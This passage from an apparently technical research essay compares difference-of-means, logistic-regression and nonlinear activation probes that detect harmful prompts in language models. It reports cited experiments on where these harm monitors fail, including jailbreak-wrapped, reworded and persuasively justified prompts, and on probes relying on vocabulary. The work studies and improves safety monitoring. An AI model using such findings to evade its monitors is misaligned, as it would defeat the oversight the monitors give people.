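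The scores along the original difference-of-means direction give better evidence about the order. In all five models, the middle 80% of the harmless paired requests scored higher than the middle 80% of XSTest's prompts. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. So the usual order, from lowest to highest score, was XSTest prompts, harmless requests on dangerous topics, and harmful requests on the same topics, whereas flanking would have put the harmful requests in the middle.

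The fraction of pairs in the right order was higher than the overall AUROC because the topic shifts both scores in a pair. Suppose the harmless and harmful requests score 4 and 5 on one topic, and 8 and 9 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless request at 8 scores above the harmful one at 5, so the AUROC is 0.75. If we ignore topic, the harmful requests at 5 lie between harmless groups at 4 and 8. A linear probe can still separate the classes if it finds a second direction that measures harm independently of the topic.

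The paired requests may also include a case of flanking. In Llama, 311 of 320 new AdvBench prompts and 69 of the 70 harmless paired requests exceeded the cut-off. If those harmless requests typically score higher than the AdvBench prompts, then plain harmful requests lie between two benign groups along this direction. The cut-off counts don't show which group scores higher, but Schwarz has released the individual scores, so other researchers could check.

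### A linear readout with broader training data

Better training data also helped a linear readout that was not trained on any of the matched pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted a version of Fisher's discriminant to 3,008 of them after reducing the activations to at most 150 principal components. In the three models tested, this readout separated the 70 pairs with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. Schwarz set the cut-off to catch 95% of the harmful requests in the rest of the collection. At that cut-off, the readout blocked one of the 479 harmless requests in the same set.

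At the same cut-off, the readout caught 94–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and blocked 16–26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, it caught 81–91% and blocked 5–14%. So one linear direction could separate most harmful requests from two different collections of harmless ones, which is better evidence against flanking than training on the pairs alone would provide.

A nonlinear alternative did no better, with an AUROC of 0.943 to 0.964. For each request, it estimated the spread from only the 125 nearest training examples in each class, so the boundary could change from place to place.

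The broader training data may not account for all of the improvement over the first experiment, because Schwarz also changed the layers, the prompt format and the method of combining tokens. The cut-off test may make these two readouts look slightly too good, because Schwarz chose them already knowing that they ranked the pairs well.

### Learned directions and harder training examples

Difference of means and logistic regression can give almost the same direction on an easy training set and very different directions on a hard one. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, measured this in 15 chat models at the last token of the user's request. They began with about 100 harmful prompts that each model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. The logistic regression direction was only about 3° from the difference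 of means on these prompts.

They then built a harder training set with up to 2,000 examples per class. Almost four fifths of its harmless prompts came from collections that test for needless refusals, and its harmful prompts included many that don't sound dangerous. The two directions were about 13° apart with 100 examples per class from this set and 71° apart with 2,000.

The test set contained 2,248 rewritten prompts whose wording suggested the wrong class. The harmful prompts included requests that used slang or technical language, gave a persuasive justification, or were placed inside a jailbreak. The harmless prompts either used violent words for an innocent task or were placed inside the same kind of jailbreak. With 2,000 training examples per class, the median AUROC was 0.741 for the difference of means and 0.806 for the learned direction.

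A small example shows why the learned direction does better. Suppose one axis measures alarming wording and a second measures whether the request is harmful. Ordinary benign prompts are centered at (0, 0), harmless prompts with alarming wording at (4, 0) and harmful prompts at (4, 2), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. The table shows how well three directions separate the harmful prompts from each benign group. We use Fisher's discriminant in place of logistic regression because we can work it out by hand.

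| Benign training examples | Method | AUROC against ordinary prompts | AUROC against alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Difference of means | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Both kinds equally | Difference of means | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| Both kinds equally | Fisher's discriminant | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Adding the alarming prompts moves the benign average towards the harmful one on the first axis, so the difference of means relies less on wording. Fisher's discriminant relies on it even less, because wording now varies widely within the benign class. It loses a little accuracy on ordinary prompts but gains more on the difficult ones.

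If the harmful prompts were instead at (2, 0), halfway between the benign groups, adding the alarming prompts would make the class means equal, and both methods would learn nothing. A researcher can therefore test for flanking by adding the suspected second benign group to the training set. If a linear probe improves on new examples from both benign groups, the harmful class isn't between them. If the probe gets much worse while a nonlinear readout improves, flanking is the likely cause.

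Mishra and colleagues found no sign of that collapse. They tested their activation readouts on held-out prompts from the same sources as the harder training set. Those sources included both ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that sound harmful, yet the readouts had an AUROC of at least 0.998. A sizeable benign group beyond the harmful prompts would have lowered this figure. But a classifier that only counted words also reached 0.96 to 0.98, so some of the readouts' success may come from differences between the sources.

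Learned directions don't have the same advantage everywhere. In the hallucination experiments, logistic regression averaged 0.952 and the difference of means 0.834. Lee and colleagues closed about 73% of that gap with another linear method, a version of Fisher's discriminant that limits errors in the covariance matrix. In Agarwal's benchmark, the difference of means had a slightly higher average AUROC than logistic regression, 0.737 against 0.731. Five concepts in that benchmark have near-identical passages with opposite labels, which may have lowered the average for logistic regression because it can memorise passages more easily.

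### Linear and nonlinear readouts on rewritten prompts

In the 15-model experiment, Mishra and colleagues also compared a linear probe with a small network on the rewritten prompts. Both had a median AUROC of 0.809 after training on 2,000 examples per class. But when each readout was allowed to flag as many benign prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%, the network caught 36.0% of the harmful prompts and the linear probe caught 31.5%.

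The network's advantage was not consistent. With 500 training examples per class, the network caught 32.4% and the linear probe caught 36.6%. The network also did slightly worse at the last token before the model's reply, with both training set sizes. In each model, the cut-off depended on only about 24 flagged benign prompts, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

The problem is much larger when the benign prompts are split by type. Mishra and colleagues also set the cut-off using only the harmless prompts with alarming words. With this cut-off, the linear probe at the end of the user's request caught a share of harmful prompts about 47 percentage points higher than the share the model refused. But it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wording, and the small network flagged 65%.

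Harmless prompts with alarming words therefore tend to score low, while harmless prompts inside a jailbreak often score as high as harmful ones. Roughly 80% of harmful prompts exceeded the same cut-off, compared with 59% of the harmless jailbreaks, so the harmful class as a whole does not lie between the two benign groups. Some kinds of harmful prompt still could, most obviously plainly worded requests, which have no jailbreak wording to raise their scores.

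Missing training examples are the simpler explanation here too. The harder training set contained many harmless prompts with alarming wording but did not draw on any collection of jailbreak-style prompts. Adding harmless and harmful jailbreaks to the training set and refitting both readouts would test this explanation. The linear probe should then improve on harmless jailbreaks while still detecting plainly worded harmful requests, unless those requests do lie between two groups of harmless prompts.

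### Success from wording alone

Vocabulary alone can produce a high score, as it probably did at the earliest Olmo checkpoints. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same broad data as the activation readouts, one using words and word pairs and the other using short strings of characters. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 for separating AdvBench from XSTest, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 matched pairs.

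The text classifiers recovered when they were trained on matched pairs, with AUROCs of about 0.955 on pairs they hadn't seen. Adding the activation readout's predictions to a text classifier didn't improve it in any of the three models tested. The pairs must therefore differ in vocabulary as well as in meaning. This is consistent with an automated check that rated only 72% of the 450 pairs across all four sets as using the same form of request. The near-perfect linear separation after matched training shows that a flat boundary exists, but that boundary may follow wording the drafting models tended to use for each class.

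Mishra and colleagues made a similar comparison with sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate, smaller model produces to summarise a text. On the rewritten prompts, a linear classifier on embeddings had a median AUROC of 0.794 and a small network 0.811, about the same as the two readouts on activations. But on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, the linear probe on activations scored 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on embeddings. So the probes were not relying only on information that any text classifier could find.

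Earlier work had found that probes can rely on surface patterns. Schwarz reports that Wang and colleagues showed in *False Sense of Security* (2025) that classifiers based on short word sequences could compete with probes that detect malicious inputs, and that the probes failed when the text was changed in controlled ways. Making such a probe nonlinear would not fix this, because it can still learn the same trigger words.

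More varied examples help only if the label follows a pattern that a readout can learn. If the label depends on a pseudorandom function of the activation with a secret key, no linear or nonlinear readout that can be trained efficiently will predict it on new examples better than chance.
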